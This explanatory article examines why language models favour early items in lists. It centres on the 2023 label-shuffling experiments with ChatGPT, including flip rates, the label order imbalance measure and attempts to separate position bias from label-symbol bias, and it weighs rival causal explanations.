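# Why language models favour early items in a list: the label-list experiments and the rival explanations

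## What it means for a language model to favour early items

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. People often ask such models to pick one item from a list, such as the category that fits an email or the best of several answers. Many models pick early items more often than their content warrants, a tendency called primacy bias. Researchers documented it in experiments on ChatGPT in 2023, and they still disagree about its cause.

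In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a numbered list of labels for what a bank customer might want, beginning with "change pin", "card arrival" and "activate my card", followed by a message such as "I need a new PIN." ChatGPT had to name the label that matched the message. The order of the labels carries no information about the customer, so a reliable classifier would give the same answer in any order. Yet when the researchers reshuffled the labels for Banking77, a collection of bank customers' queries, ChatGPT's answer changed on 35.7% of the messages. These changes show that order matters, but not which positions ChatGPT favours. A separate count of the positions it chose showed that it tended to pick labels nearer the top.

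### Choosing, recalling and attending

Primacy bias is a tendency to choose early items when selecting among alternatives. It differs from the primacy effect, a term from the psychology of memory for when a person or a model recalls early items more accurately than later ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that attention, the operation inside a model that draws information from one part of a text into another, often gives the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) very high weight even when they are irrelevant to the meaning.

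The best-known accuracy result comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last and lower in between, a U-shaped pattern known as "lost in the middle". GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 points in the worst case, and with the answer in the middle of 20 or 30 documents, it did worse than with no documents at all (56.1%).

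Researchers' terms do not follow these distinctions. Wang and colleagues call biased choice a "primacy effect", while Liu and colleagues use "primacy bias" for better accuracy on information at the start. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) treats primacy bias and attention sinks (tokens, usually the first, that receive much attention whatever their meaning) as the same thing. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, groups results about choice, retrieval and attention together. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) credits Liu and colleagues with observing that tokens in the middle receive less attention, although their experiments measured answer accuracy.

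The confusion matters because a model can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose a model answers "A" to every four-option multiple-choice question. It scores 100% when the correct option comes first and 0% otherwise, but it might still be able to repeat all four options perfectly. Another model might recall the first option best but still reject it whenever it is wrong.

Real models show a similar split. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested the same eight models on both kinds of task. In multiple choice, the models generally did best by a clear margin when the correct option came first. When they had to find the one useful document among 20, most did best with it at either end. A single preference for early material would not produce both curves. (The option in first place always carried the letter A, so part of the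 multiple-choice result may be a liking for the letter.)

The U-shape has become shallow in large models. On English questions, Li and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 points between the best and worst document positions for GPT-5.2, and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. But *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) still measured drops for material in the middle across nine recent models. The shape also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, accuracy was lowest in the middle for word-level and paragraph-level tasks, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence.

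Attention is even less directly related to which item a model chooses. An attention weight multiplies the vector a token supplies, so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing. The first token of a prompt usually belongs to an instruction or a formatting marker, so heavy attention to it gives Label 1 no obvious advantage over Label 40. A model could also favour Label 1 without attending to it more than to the other labels, because it produces the number 1 more readily than the number 40.

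### How a transformer processes a list

Nearly all the models in this debate are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for translation. A transformer splits text into tokens, turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

In each attention layer, every position computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The query of one position, multiplied with the key of another, gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first:

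score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Models that generate text usually add a causal mask, which lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are zero. In a list of 40 labels, every later label can draw on Label 1, but the model computes its representation of Label 1 without any information about the labels that follow. Label 40 can draw on all the others, though only the text after the list can draw on it.

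Attention without a mask does not account for order, so it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words. Transformers therefore use positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector, and later models use other schemes. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes positional encoding, which concerns how a model represents order, from position bias, which concerns how the architecture processes it.

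Morita argues that a transformer has no ordering mechanism apart from positional encoding, so its primacy effects must come from the training data or the task. The premise is true of a transformer without a mask. With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, while the last can attend to every token, and this difference exists before training. Experiments are needed to show whether it is large enough to matter in a trained model, but the argument from architecture alone cannot rule it out.

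Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so a position's own representation is carried forward unchanged and combined with whatever attention brings in. This limits how thoroughly the layers can mix positions together. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, an earlier analysis that left out residual connections predicted that cumulative attention would collapse onto the first token as the number of layers grows, but large modern models show no such collapse.

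Training begins with pre-training on a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. The usual goal is the next-token objective. At each place in a text the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The right token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the total loss, and fine-tuning then changes the same weights further. Developers typically train on example answers first and then on people's rankings of the model's own answers (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Human habits could therefore enter through the text or through the rankings.

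### Three meanings of "autoregressive"

Researchers often attribute primacy bias to the fact that language models are "autoregressive". The word covers three features:

- a training loss on every next token;
- reading the input from left to right, under a causal mask;
- writing the output from left to right, one token at a time.

Vaswani and colleagues used "autoregressive" only for how their model generated output. At each step, the model took the symbols it had already generated as additional input for generating the next one. But it processed the source sentence with an encoder, a part of the network with no causal mask, so every position could attend to every other.

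Other designs separate the features differently. BERT, an older model for analysing text, learned by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes ordinary next-token prediction as a special case of this task where everything to the right is hidden. Diffusion language models such as Dream-7B start from blanks and fill them in over several passes, using attention in both directions.

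| Model | Loss on every next token | Reads input left to right only | Writes left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and most chat models | yes, in pre-training | yes | yes |
| 2017 translation transformer | on the translation only | no | yes |
| BERT | no | no | does not write text |
| Dream-7B | at first; a different loss in later training | no | no |

The loss and the mask usually come together because, without the mask, a model could copy the next token and would learn nothing from the loss. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the mask's purpose is to prevent this copying. The mask does not depend on the loss, though, so a developer can keep the mask and compute the loss only on the final answer. This makes it possible to test the two separately.

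Comparisons between existing models seldom isolate a single cause. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, which reads its input in both directions and writes from left to right. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions for the document containing the answer, as long as the input was no longer than those it had seen in training. On longer inputs, accuracy dipped when that document was in the middle. They suggested that reading in both directions helps a model judge the relative importance of documents. But Flan-UL2 was also trained differently from the models they compared it with, so the result can't show whether reading direction caused the difference.

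Dream-7B raises the same difficulty. In *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026), it answered perfectly at every position in contexts of up to 4,000 tokens. From 8,000 tokens, it was more accurate when the relevant material was close to the answer, and material at the beginning had no advantage. This fits the idea that reading left to right favours early material. But Dream-7B also writes differently from an ordinary next-token model, and its developers started from the weights of such a model and trained it further with a different loss. Either change could also explain the result. Both experiments also measured retrieval rather than choice among alternatives.

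### The human findings behind the name

The word "primacy" comes from psychology, where it also has more than one meaning. In 1962 Bennet Murdock read lists of 10 to 40 words to 103 students in six groups, at one word every second or every two seconds. He asked them to recall as many words as they could in any order, a task called free recall. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* describes the results as a curve of recall against place in the list, with an advantage for the first three or four words, a flat middle, and a longer stretch of good recall over the last eight. Liu and colleagues later found a similar curve in models and noted the resemblance.

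People and language models can show similar curves for different reasons. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, people rehearsed aloud while they studied a list. They repeated the early words most, and the more often they repeated a word, the more likely they were to recall it. The review *Specialized recall procedures* reports that slower presentation, which leaves more time for rehearsal, strengthens the human primacy effect. A transformer does not need to repeat Label 1 to keep it available. Liu and colleagues point out that attention can technically retrieve any token in the input equally well.

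In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch read one group of 34 people a description of a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. A second group, of 24, heard the same six words in reverse. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second pictured a person whose difficulties held back his abilities. Asch thought that the first words set the direction of the impression and that people interpreted the later ones to fit it. He wrote that this was not primacy "in the sense of Ebbinghaus", the nineteenth-century pioneer of memory research, because the effect depended more on how each word's meaning related to the words after it than on its position.

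Wang and colleagues cite Asch for the claim that people recall the start of a list better, but his experiment did not test this. Neither his study nor Murdock's closely matches the task with the bank's list. Murdock's students had to reproduce the items and Asch's listeners had to combine them into one impression of a person, whereas ChatGPT had to select one label. A closer human parallel, which Wang and colleagues also mention, is the tendency to click on results near the top of a search page regardless of their relevance.

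### Three explanations

The first explanation is that people favour early items, and models learn this bias from the human writing and judgements they are trained on. The second is that next-token training produces the bias whatever the text contains, because early tokens serve as input to more predictions than later ones and the model learns to rely on them. The third is that the causal mask produces the bias by giving early tokens more routes to the answer with every added layer. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the mask therefore favours early tokens before training has begun.

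## The 2023 experiments with shuffled label lists

Wang and colleagues presented their paper in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The paper is about classification, the task of assigning each text to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers used to train a separate model for this on many labelled examples. With ChatGPT, they could list the categories in the prompt and ask which one fitted.

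### The prompt and the datasets

Like the prompt about the bank customer's PIN, every prompt contained numbered labels, then the text to classify, then a question about which label matched it, with no worked examples. Before every query, the researchers put the labels in a new random order, a procedure called label shuffling. They numbered each new list from the top, so a label's number always matched its position. Morita later objected to this.

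The researchers sent the prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to developers. They set its temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0. At that setting, the model should always produce the most probable token.

Three of the seven datasets test relation extraction, where the model reads a sentence that mentions two people, places or organisations and names the relation between them. In "Mary gave birth to Jerry", for example, the relation is "parents" (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*). One of the labels is for pairs with no relation. The original dataset is TACRED. Researchers later corrected its labels to produce the other two, TACREV and Re-TACRED.

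Banking77 and MASSIVE test intent detection, or working out what a user wants. Banking77 contains messages from bank customers, and MASSIVE contains requests to a voice assistant. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments sorted into 27 emotions and a neutral category, and 20 Newsgroups contains posts sorted by the discussion group they came from. The researchers chose mainly relation extraction and intent detection because these tasks have long label lists, which make a position effect easier to detect.

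For comparison, they trained BERT on these tasks. They added a classification head, a small network that scores every label using BERT's representation of the text. The label with the highest score is the answer.

### How often the answer changed

To measure sensitivity to order, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels twice for each test case, producing two prompts that differed only in label order. They gave both prompts to ChatGPT and compared the labels it chose by name, ignoring their numbers. If ChatGPT chose "change pin" when it was Label 3 and again when it was Label 41, the answer counted as unchanged. The flip rate is the share of test cases in which the answer changed.

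| Dataset | Labels | ChatGPT's flip rate | Flip rate of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-TACRED | 40 | 88.6% | 97.5% |
| TACRED | 42 | 87.9% | 97.6% |
| TACREV | 42 | 85.9% | 97.6% |
| GoEmotions | 28 | 69.3% | 96.4% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 35.7% | 98.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 34.1% | 95.0% |
| MASSIVE | 60 | 32.8% | 98.3% |

On TACRED, ChatGPT gave the same answer twice on only about one case in eight.

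The last column shows why flips alone are not evidence of primacy bias. A program that picks one of 42 labels at random has no preference for any position, but its answer changes 97.6% of the time because it picks the same label twice with a probability of only 1/42. A program that always picks the top label, or always picks the bottom one, has the same flip rate, because the chance that two shuffles put the same label in that position is also 1/42. A high flip rate shows that many of the answers depend on something other than the text, which could be chance, a preference for the top of the list or a preference for the bottom.

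Flips put a ceiling on accuracy, which Wang and colleagues did not report. If each case has one correct label, at least one of two different answers must be wrong, so ChatGPT's average accuracy over the two shuffles cannot have exceeded 100% minus half the flip rate, or about 56% on TACRED and 82% on Banking77.

BERT's flip rate was 0.0% on all seven datasets. Wang and colleagues contrast this consistency with ChatGPT's behaviour, but the design guarantees it. BERT's input contains only the text to classify, and its labels are fixed outputs of the classification head, so shuffling the label list doesn't change its input. A fairer comparison would be with another model that has to take the labels from the prompt.

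Some of ChatGPT's answer changes may also be unrelated to label order. A model on a company's servers can give different answers to an identical prompt even at temperature 0, for instance because small rounding differences tip a close decision. The usual check is to send the same prompt twice with the labels in the same order and subtract the changes that occur anyway. Wang and colleagues report no such check. If ChatGPT changed its answer on, say, 5% of identical Banking77 prompts, some of the 35.7% would be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the 87.9% on TACRED.

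The table contains a hint that something besides the order varied between runs. TACREV's test set has the same sentences and the same 42 candidate labels as TACRED's, and only the answer key differs. The flip rate doesn't depend on the answer key, so ChatGPT got the same questions in both tests and the results should be nearly the same. Over 15,509 cases, random shuffling would usually produce a difference of less than half a percentage point, but the reported difference is two points. The model may have changed between the runs, or the researchers may have used only part of each test set, though they say they measured all the test cases.

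### Which positions ChatGPT chose

Wang and colleagues measured the direction of the bias separately, by recording the label index of each answer, which is the number printed beside the chosen label. Suppose a classifier always correctly labels messages about changing a PIN. Shuffling puts "change pin" in every position equally often, so over many messages the classifier's choices will be spread evenly down the list. The same is true of a classifier that is consistently wrong, or one that picks labels at random. The spread will be uneven only if the classifier's choice depends on a label's position or number.

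ChatGPT consistently favoured labels near the top of the list on every dataset for which the researchers plotted its choices. This is the paper's main evidence for primacy bias, and it is much better evidence than the flips. Because the order was random, the content of the labels cannot explain the preference. Random variation in ChatGPT's answers cannot explain it either, because it would not favour the top of the list.

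To put a number on the lean, the researchers used label order imbalance (LOI), the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distribution of chosen positions and a uniform one. Call the observed shares P and the uniform shares U. The calculation first averages them position by position into a third distribution, M:

M = (P + U) / 2

It then measures how far P and U each lie from M, and averages the two results:

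LOI = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ uᵢ log(uᵢ / mᵢ)

The LOI is 0 when a model chooses all positions equally often, and it grows as the choices become more concentrated.

A model choosing from a list of four labels might pick the first 50% of the time, the second 25%, the third 15% and the fourth 10%. With a uniform distribution, it would pick each label 25% of the time.

| Position | P | U | M |
|---|---|---|---|
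| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

With natural logarithms, the sum for P is

0.50 ln(0.50/0.375) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.25) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.20) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.175)
= 0.144 + 0 − 0.043 − 0.056 = 0.045

and the sum for U is

0.25 ln(0.25/0.375) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.25) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.175)
= −0.101 + 0 + 0.056 + 0.089 = 0.044

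Their average is about 0.044, so the LOI is 4.4%. The LOI would be the same if the model had favoured the last label, choosing the four positions 10, 15, 25 and 50% of the time. Because the LOI measures the size of a preference but not its direction, the plots of chosen positions are also needed.

Wang and colleagues calculated the LOI for four of the seven datasets:

| Dataset | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with chain of thought | BERT |
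|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 57.9% | 57.6% | 1.8% |
| TACREV | 57.8% | 57.9% | 1.9% |
| Re-TACRED | 58.1% | 58.3% | 2.3% |
| Banking77 | 18.8% | 18.6% | 2.1% |

BERT's LOI values are bound to be low, just as its flip rate is bound to be zero. The shuffle alone determines where its chosen label lands, so the label's position is random. The values still show how large an LOI can arise by chance in a finite number of cases, and ChatGPT's values are far above that level.

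### What an LOI of 57.9% means

The percentages are hard to interpret because the paper does not specify the base of the logarithm, or whether the figures are the divergence itself or its square root, which many researchers use because it behaves like a true distance. These choices make a large difference to the figures. The table below gives the LOI of the four-label example under each version of the formula. It also converts TACRED's 57.9% into the equivalent bias of a simpler model, which chooses evenly among the first few of 42 labels and never picks the rest.

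| Version of the formula | LOI of the four-label example | 57.9% on TACRED is like choosing evenly among |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, natural logarithm | 4.4% | the first 2 or 3 labels |
| Divergence, base 2 | 6.4% | the first 9 or 10 |
| Square root, natural logarithm | 21.0% | the first 13 |
| Square root, base 2 | 25.2% | the first 20 |

The published number is compatible with a model that hardly uses the labels after the third and with one that underuses the second half of the list, although the first problem is much more serious.

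BERT's values offer a way to narrow this down. When positions are purely random, the divergence in natural logarithms comes out on average at about

(k − 1) / 8n

for k labels and n cases. The 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, which uses the same kind of measure and also leaves the base and the root unspecified, lists 15,509 test cases and 42 labels for TACRED. That gives an expected divergence of 0.03% and an expected square root of 1.8%. The reported value for BERT is 1.8%. For TACREV the expected root is again 1.8%, against a reported 1.9%, and for Re-TACRED, with 13,418 cases and 40 labels, it is 1.9% against 2.3%. The plain divergence would be dozens of times too small in all three.

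So the figures are probably square roots of the divergence, but Banking77 does not fit. With 3,080 test messages and 77 labels, chance alone should produce a square root of about 5.6%, or a plain divergence of about 0.3%. The reported 2.1% is well below the first value and well above the second. Perhaps the researchers shuffled the labels several times for each message, which would reduce the effect of chance. The base of the logarithm is also uncertain, because the natural logarithm fits TACRED better, base 2 fits Re-TACRED better, and neither is far enough off to rule out.

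If the figures are square roots with natural logarithms, ChatGPT's bias on TACRED was about as strong as that of a model choosing evenly among the first 13 of 42 labels. On Banking77, an LOI of 18.8% would correspond to a much milder bias, equivalent to choosing evenly among roughly the first 69 of 77. In both cases, ChatGPT presumably chose labels gradually less often further down the list, without a sharp cut-off.

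### Which cases the count includes

It is also unclear which cases the position count covers. Wang and colleagues restrict it to cases where the answer changed after shuffling when they describe their method, but their formula for the LOI and their description of the plots refer to the whole test set. BERT's answers never changed, so the narrower rule would have left no cases to count, yet the paper gives an LOI for BERT. BERT's figures must therefore cover all cases. ChatGPT's probably do too, but the paper is unclear on this.

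Leaving out the cases that ChatGPT answers the same way in any order cannot create a bias towards the top of the list, because a model unaffected by position would choose evenly across positions in the remaining cases too. It could make an existing bias look larger, however, because the stable cases contribute an even spread of positions and including them dilutes the bias in the rest.

The dilution would be slight on TACRED, where only 12.1% of the answers stayed the same, but it could be considerable on Banking77, where 64.3% did.

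### Harder tasks and stronger bias

Wang and colleagues concluded that the bias grows as the task gets harder. ChatGPT's answers changed far more often in relation extraction than in intent detection, with an LOI about three times as high. They cite earlier work showing that large language models find information extraction hard, and suggest that ChatGPT relies more on label order when it cannot get enough information from the text.

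The flip rates support this to a degree. They rule out list length as the main reason for the differences, since Banking77 has the longest list and one of the lowest flip rates. GoEmotions has only 28 labels but a flip rate of 69.3%. Classifying emotions is plausibly harder than recognising a banking request, because a single comment can express several feelings at once. But the researchers did not measure difficulty. The natural measure would have been ChatGPT's accuracy on each dataset or, better, on each case, to see whether the bias was concentrated in the cases it got wrong.

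The four datasets provide less evidence about the LOI than their number suggests. Three are versions of TACRED, built from the same collection of sentences, and their values lie within 0.3 points of one another. The comparison is therefore between one hard task and one easier task, which also differ in the type of text, the type of label and whether there is a "no relation" option.

Even if difficulty is the reason, the way the LOI works could produce much of the pattern. If the model in the earlier example chooses the four labels 50, 25, 15 and 10% of the time only when it is unsure, its LOI is 4.4% on a task where it is always unsure. On an easier task, it knows the answer in half the cases, and its choices in those cases are spread evenly across the labels. Its overall shares become 37.5, 25, 20 and 17.5%, and the LOI drops to 1.1%. (The square root drops from 21.0% to 10.5%.) The LOI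 falls because the model is unsure less often, even though it favours early labels just as strongly when it is unsure.

Wang and colleagues may have meant only this. If so, a theory of the bias would need to explain a preference for early labels that appears when the text does not settle the answer, but not one that varies in strength between tasks. This reasoning would not hold if the LOI covered only the cases where the answer changed. The stable answers would then already be excluded, and the lower value on Banking77 would suggest that ChatGPT's preference for early labels was weaker there even among the uncertain cases.

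### The effect of reasoning before answering

The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This made practically no difference, although a model that goes through the evidence in the text might be expected to rely less on the order of the labels. The LOI fell by 0.3 points on TACRED and 0.2 on Banking77, and rose by 0.1 on TACREV and 0.2 on Re-TACRED.

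Wang and colleagues suggest that "slow thinking" does not necessarily remove the bias from the reasoning steps. ChatGPT might, for example, name an early label in its first sentence and then generate reasoning to support it. They report no analysis of the reasoning text, which would be needed to check this. They also give no flip rates for these prompts, so chain of thought could have made the answers more or less stable without changing the overall distribution of positions. The null result comes from a 2023 model prompted to reason, and is weak evidence about later models trained to reason at length.

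### What the experiments could show about the cause

Wang and colleagues tested only one language model that had to read the list, and they recommended repeating the work on others. *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models* (Guo and Vosoughi, 2024) found that position effects were widespread across models and tasks, though they varied in strength. Wang and colleagues also cite work from 2021 that found a recency bias in language models given worked examples in the prompt. Those models tended to repeat the answers of the last examples. That task differs from choosing among candidate labels, but the result shows that language models do not always favour the early material in a prompt.

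The paper suggests, as "one possible explanation", that ChatGPT inherited its preference for early labels from people. In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues write more firmly of the "risk of inheriting" human biases.

None of Wang and colleagues' experiments tests whether the model inherited its bias from human writing. They all vary the order of the labels in the prompt and keep the model fixed, but a test of inheritance would have to vary the training data. Outsiders could not do this with ChatGPT because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the model. BERT also learned from human writing, and the researchers then trained it further on labels that people had assigned. Its lack of bias is not evidence against inheritance, though, because it never sees the list and so has no opportunity to favour the top.

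## Telling position apart from label number

The numbers printed beside the labels could also explain ChatGPT's choices. Wang and colleagues numbered every shuffled list from the top, so "Label 1" always came first. Morita, who noticed this in their published code, pointed out that ChatGPT may have favoured small numbers rather than early positions. Small numbers are more common in text than large ones. For example, 2 appears more often than 67.

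Token bias is a preference for a particular answer symbol, wherever it stands in the list. In an ordinary numbered list, a preference for the symbol "1" has the same result as a preference for the first position, but the two need different explanations. The causal mask could favour whatever comes first, but it doesn't explain a preference for a "1" printed at the bottom of the list. A preference for common numbers could come from the training text even if its writers had no preference for early items.

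Wang and colleagues don't specify whether ChatGPT answered with a label's number or its name. A number would be a natural answer to their question, "Which Label matches the intent expressed in the Target Text?" If ChatGPT replied "Label 1", a preference for small numbers could directly affect its answer. If it replied "change pin", the number could affect the answer only as part of the prompt.

A simple model of the choice gives each label a score with three parts:

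score = match + a(place) + b(number)

Here "match" is how well the label fits the text, a is the preference for its place and b is the preference for its number. The model picks the label with the highest score. In the 2023 prompts a label's number always equalled its place, so the answers depend on a and b only through their sum. More data with the same numbering would give a more precise estimate of the sum but could not separate a from b.

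### Designs that separate the two

The most direct solution is to shuffle the numbers independently of the order. A list might then begin with "Label 17: card arrival" and "Label 3: change pin". Over many shuffles every number appears equally often in every place, so a researcher can count the model's choices by place and, separately, by number. But such lists look odd, and a model may handle them less well.

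Another approach keeps the options in place and changes only their symbols. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a test of models that handle images as well as text, either replaces the letters with numbers or reverses the order of the letters. Replacing the letters shows whether the particular symbols matter, but it can't detect a bias toward the first symbol of any series, because A and 1 both come first. Reversing them can, because the first option then has the last letter.

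A researcher can also remove the labels, so that the model has to answer with the text of its chosen option. This leaves position as the only cue, but it also changes how the model answers.

Many experiments use none of these designs. As Li and colleagues did, *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through positions A to D, which changes its position and its letter together. The paper acknowledged that this method cannot separate position bias from letter bias.

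A factorial design tests every combination of position and label. Suppose a model must choose between two equally good options, labelled 1 and 2. Option 1 comes first in half the prompts, and option 2 comes first in the other half. The table gives invented rates at which the model chooses an option, by label and position.

| Option's number | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
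| 2 | 40% | 20% |

The 80% and the 20% come from the same prompts, those in the usual order, so they add up to 100%. The 40% and the 60% come from the reversed prompts. Averaging down each column gives the effect of position, and averaging along each row gives the effect of the symbol:

position effect = (80 + 40)/2 − (60 + 20)/2 = 20 points

symbol effect = (80 + 60)/2 − (40 + 20)/2 = 40 points

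In the usual order, the first option leads the second by 60 points, and two thirds of that gap follows the label number rather than the position. A researcher who used only this order might call the whole gap primacy bias. The reversed prompts separate the two effects, because the first option would still win 80% of the time if only position mattered, but 20% if only the number mattered.

The two effects can also cancel each other out. A model with a 30-point preference for the first place and a 30-point preference for the number 2 would choose each option half the time in the usual order, so it would look unbiased until someone reversed the numbers.

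### The early case for token bias

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They first moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, scored 53.1% on MMLU with the correct answers in their original places, 68.2% with them all at A and 41.2% with them all at D.

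The tested version of gpt-3.5-turbo did best when the correct answers were at C. In a sample where each letter was correct equally often, it chose A 22.5% of the time, B 25.6%, C 32.3% and D 19.6%. So it did not favour the first of four lettered options, even though a model from the same line favoured the top of the long label lists.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to separate letter from place. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that B could stand beside an option anywhere in the list. In another they removed the letters and required the model to give the option's text. They measured bias by calculating accuracy separately for each location of the correct answer and taking the standard deviation of these accuracies. The result is zero for a model that does equally well wherever the answer is. These are the results for gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions:

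| Options marked with | MMLU bias | MMLU accuracy | ARC bias | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

The bias barely changed when each letter was no longer tied to a fixed position, but it almost disappeared when the letters were removed. Zheng and colleagues concluded that token bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

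The evidence from the other models is more mixed. Averaged over all 20 models, removing the letters roughly halved the bias on MMLU, from about 12.4 to 6.0, but for Llama-2-13B the bias rose from 7.5 to 9.6. Some of the average drop may come from a change in how the researchers scored the open models. With letters, they compared the probability of each letter as the next token, and without letters, they compared the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length. The result for gpt-3.5-turbo is easier to interpret because they scored what it wrote in both cases, although it wrote a single letter when the options had letters and a whole option when they didn't.

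Zheng and colleagues also considered whether models favour the letters that appear most often as answers in their training text. They found no consistent preference among Llama models of different sizes, which they describe as trained on the same data. If frequency alone caused the preference, those models should have favoured the same letters. The result counts against a purely frequency-based explanation for letters, but less strongly against one for a list numbered from 1 to 77, where the symbols differ much more in how common they are.

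### Reversing the letters or the order

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, kept the letters and reversed one thing at a time. In one comparison the options stayed in place while the letters beside them ran from D to A. In the other, each option kept its letter while the whole list ran backwards. They counted how often the model's answer changed. The results on MMLU were:

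| Model | Changed when letters reversed | Changed when order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0% | 32.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.2% | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.1% | 49.6% |

Across six sets of questions, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues. The two groups used different versions of the model, but they also measured different things. Zheng and colleagues' measure detects only a preference that points the same way across many questions, while Wei and colleagues' count includes changes that cancel out. Suppose moving an option to the top makes a model more likely to choose it on half the questions and less likely on the other half. The model is sensitive to order, because its answers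 change often, but it has no primacy bias, because it has no overall preference for the top.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, turned this distinction into an exact formula. They rotated each question's options until every option had appeared once in every place, and measured how unevenly a model's answers fell across the letters:

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness among the questions that flip

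Stable answers are spread evenly here too, so only the questions whose answers flip can make the total uneven. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, answers tended to flip when a model's two leading options had similar probabilities. The unevenness was linked to the model's preference for particular letters, and correcting for that preference reduced the unevenness by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Letter preferences therefore seem to influence where unstable answers fall more than how many answers are unstable. But the letters always ran from A downwards, so, as Ok and colleagues acknowledge, a "letter preference" could equally be a preference for a place in the list.

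*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, by showing it the answer options from 400 legal questions without the questions themselves. The symbols used as labels hardly changed how often it chose the first option, which was 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with numbers. It chose the last option much more often, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% respectively. The paper concludes that the bias comes mainly from position and less from the symbols.

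The results rule out an aversion to the letter A itself. But the symbols always ran in their usual order, so Sonnet 4.6 could have been avoiding either the first position or the first symbol of each series. It also leaned towards the end of the list, so even if position alone were the cause, this would be a recency bias.

### Crossing order, labels and framing

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, used a full factorial design. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three groups of five countries, and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. They filled the sets at random, so neither candidate had any reason to win more than half the time. They presented each of 180 such problems in 32 versions, covering every combination of five choices:

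- letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *) as labels;
- which of the two candidates' labels came first;
- which of the two candidate sets came first;
- asking which set was "closer" or "farther";
- asking for an explanation or for none.

GPT-4 completed 5,447 of the 5,760 prompts and chose the candidate listed first 63.2% of the time. When the labels were letters, it chose B over C 74.3% of the time. Both rates would be 50% for an unbiased model.

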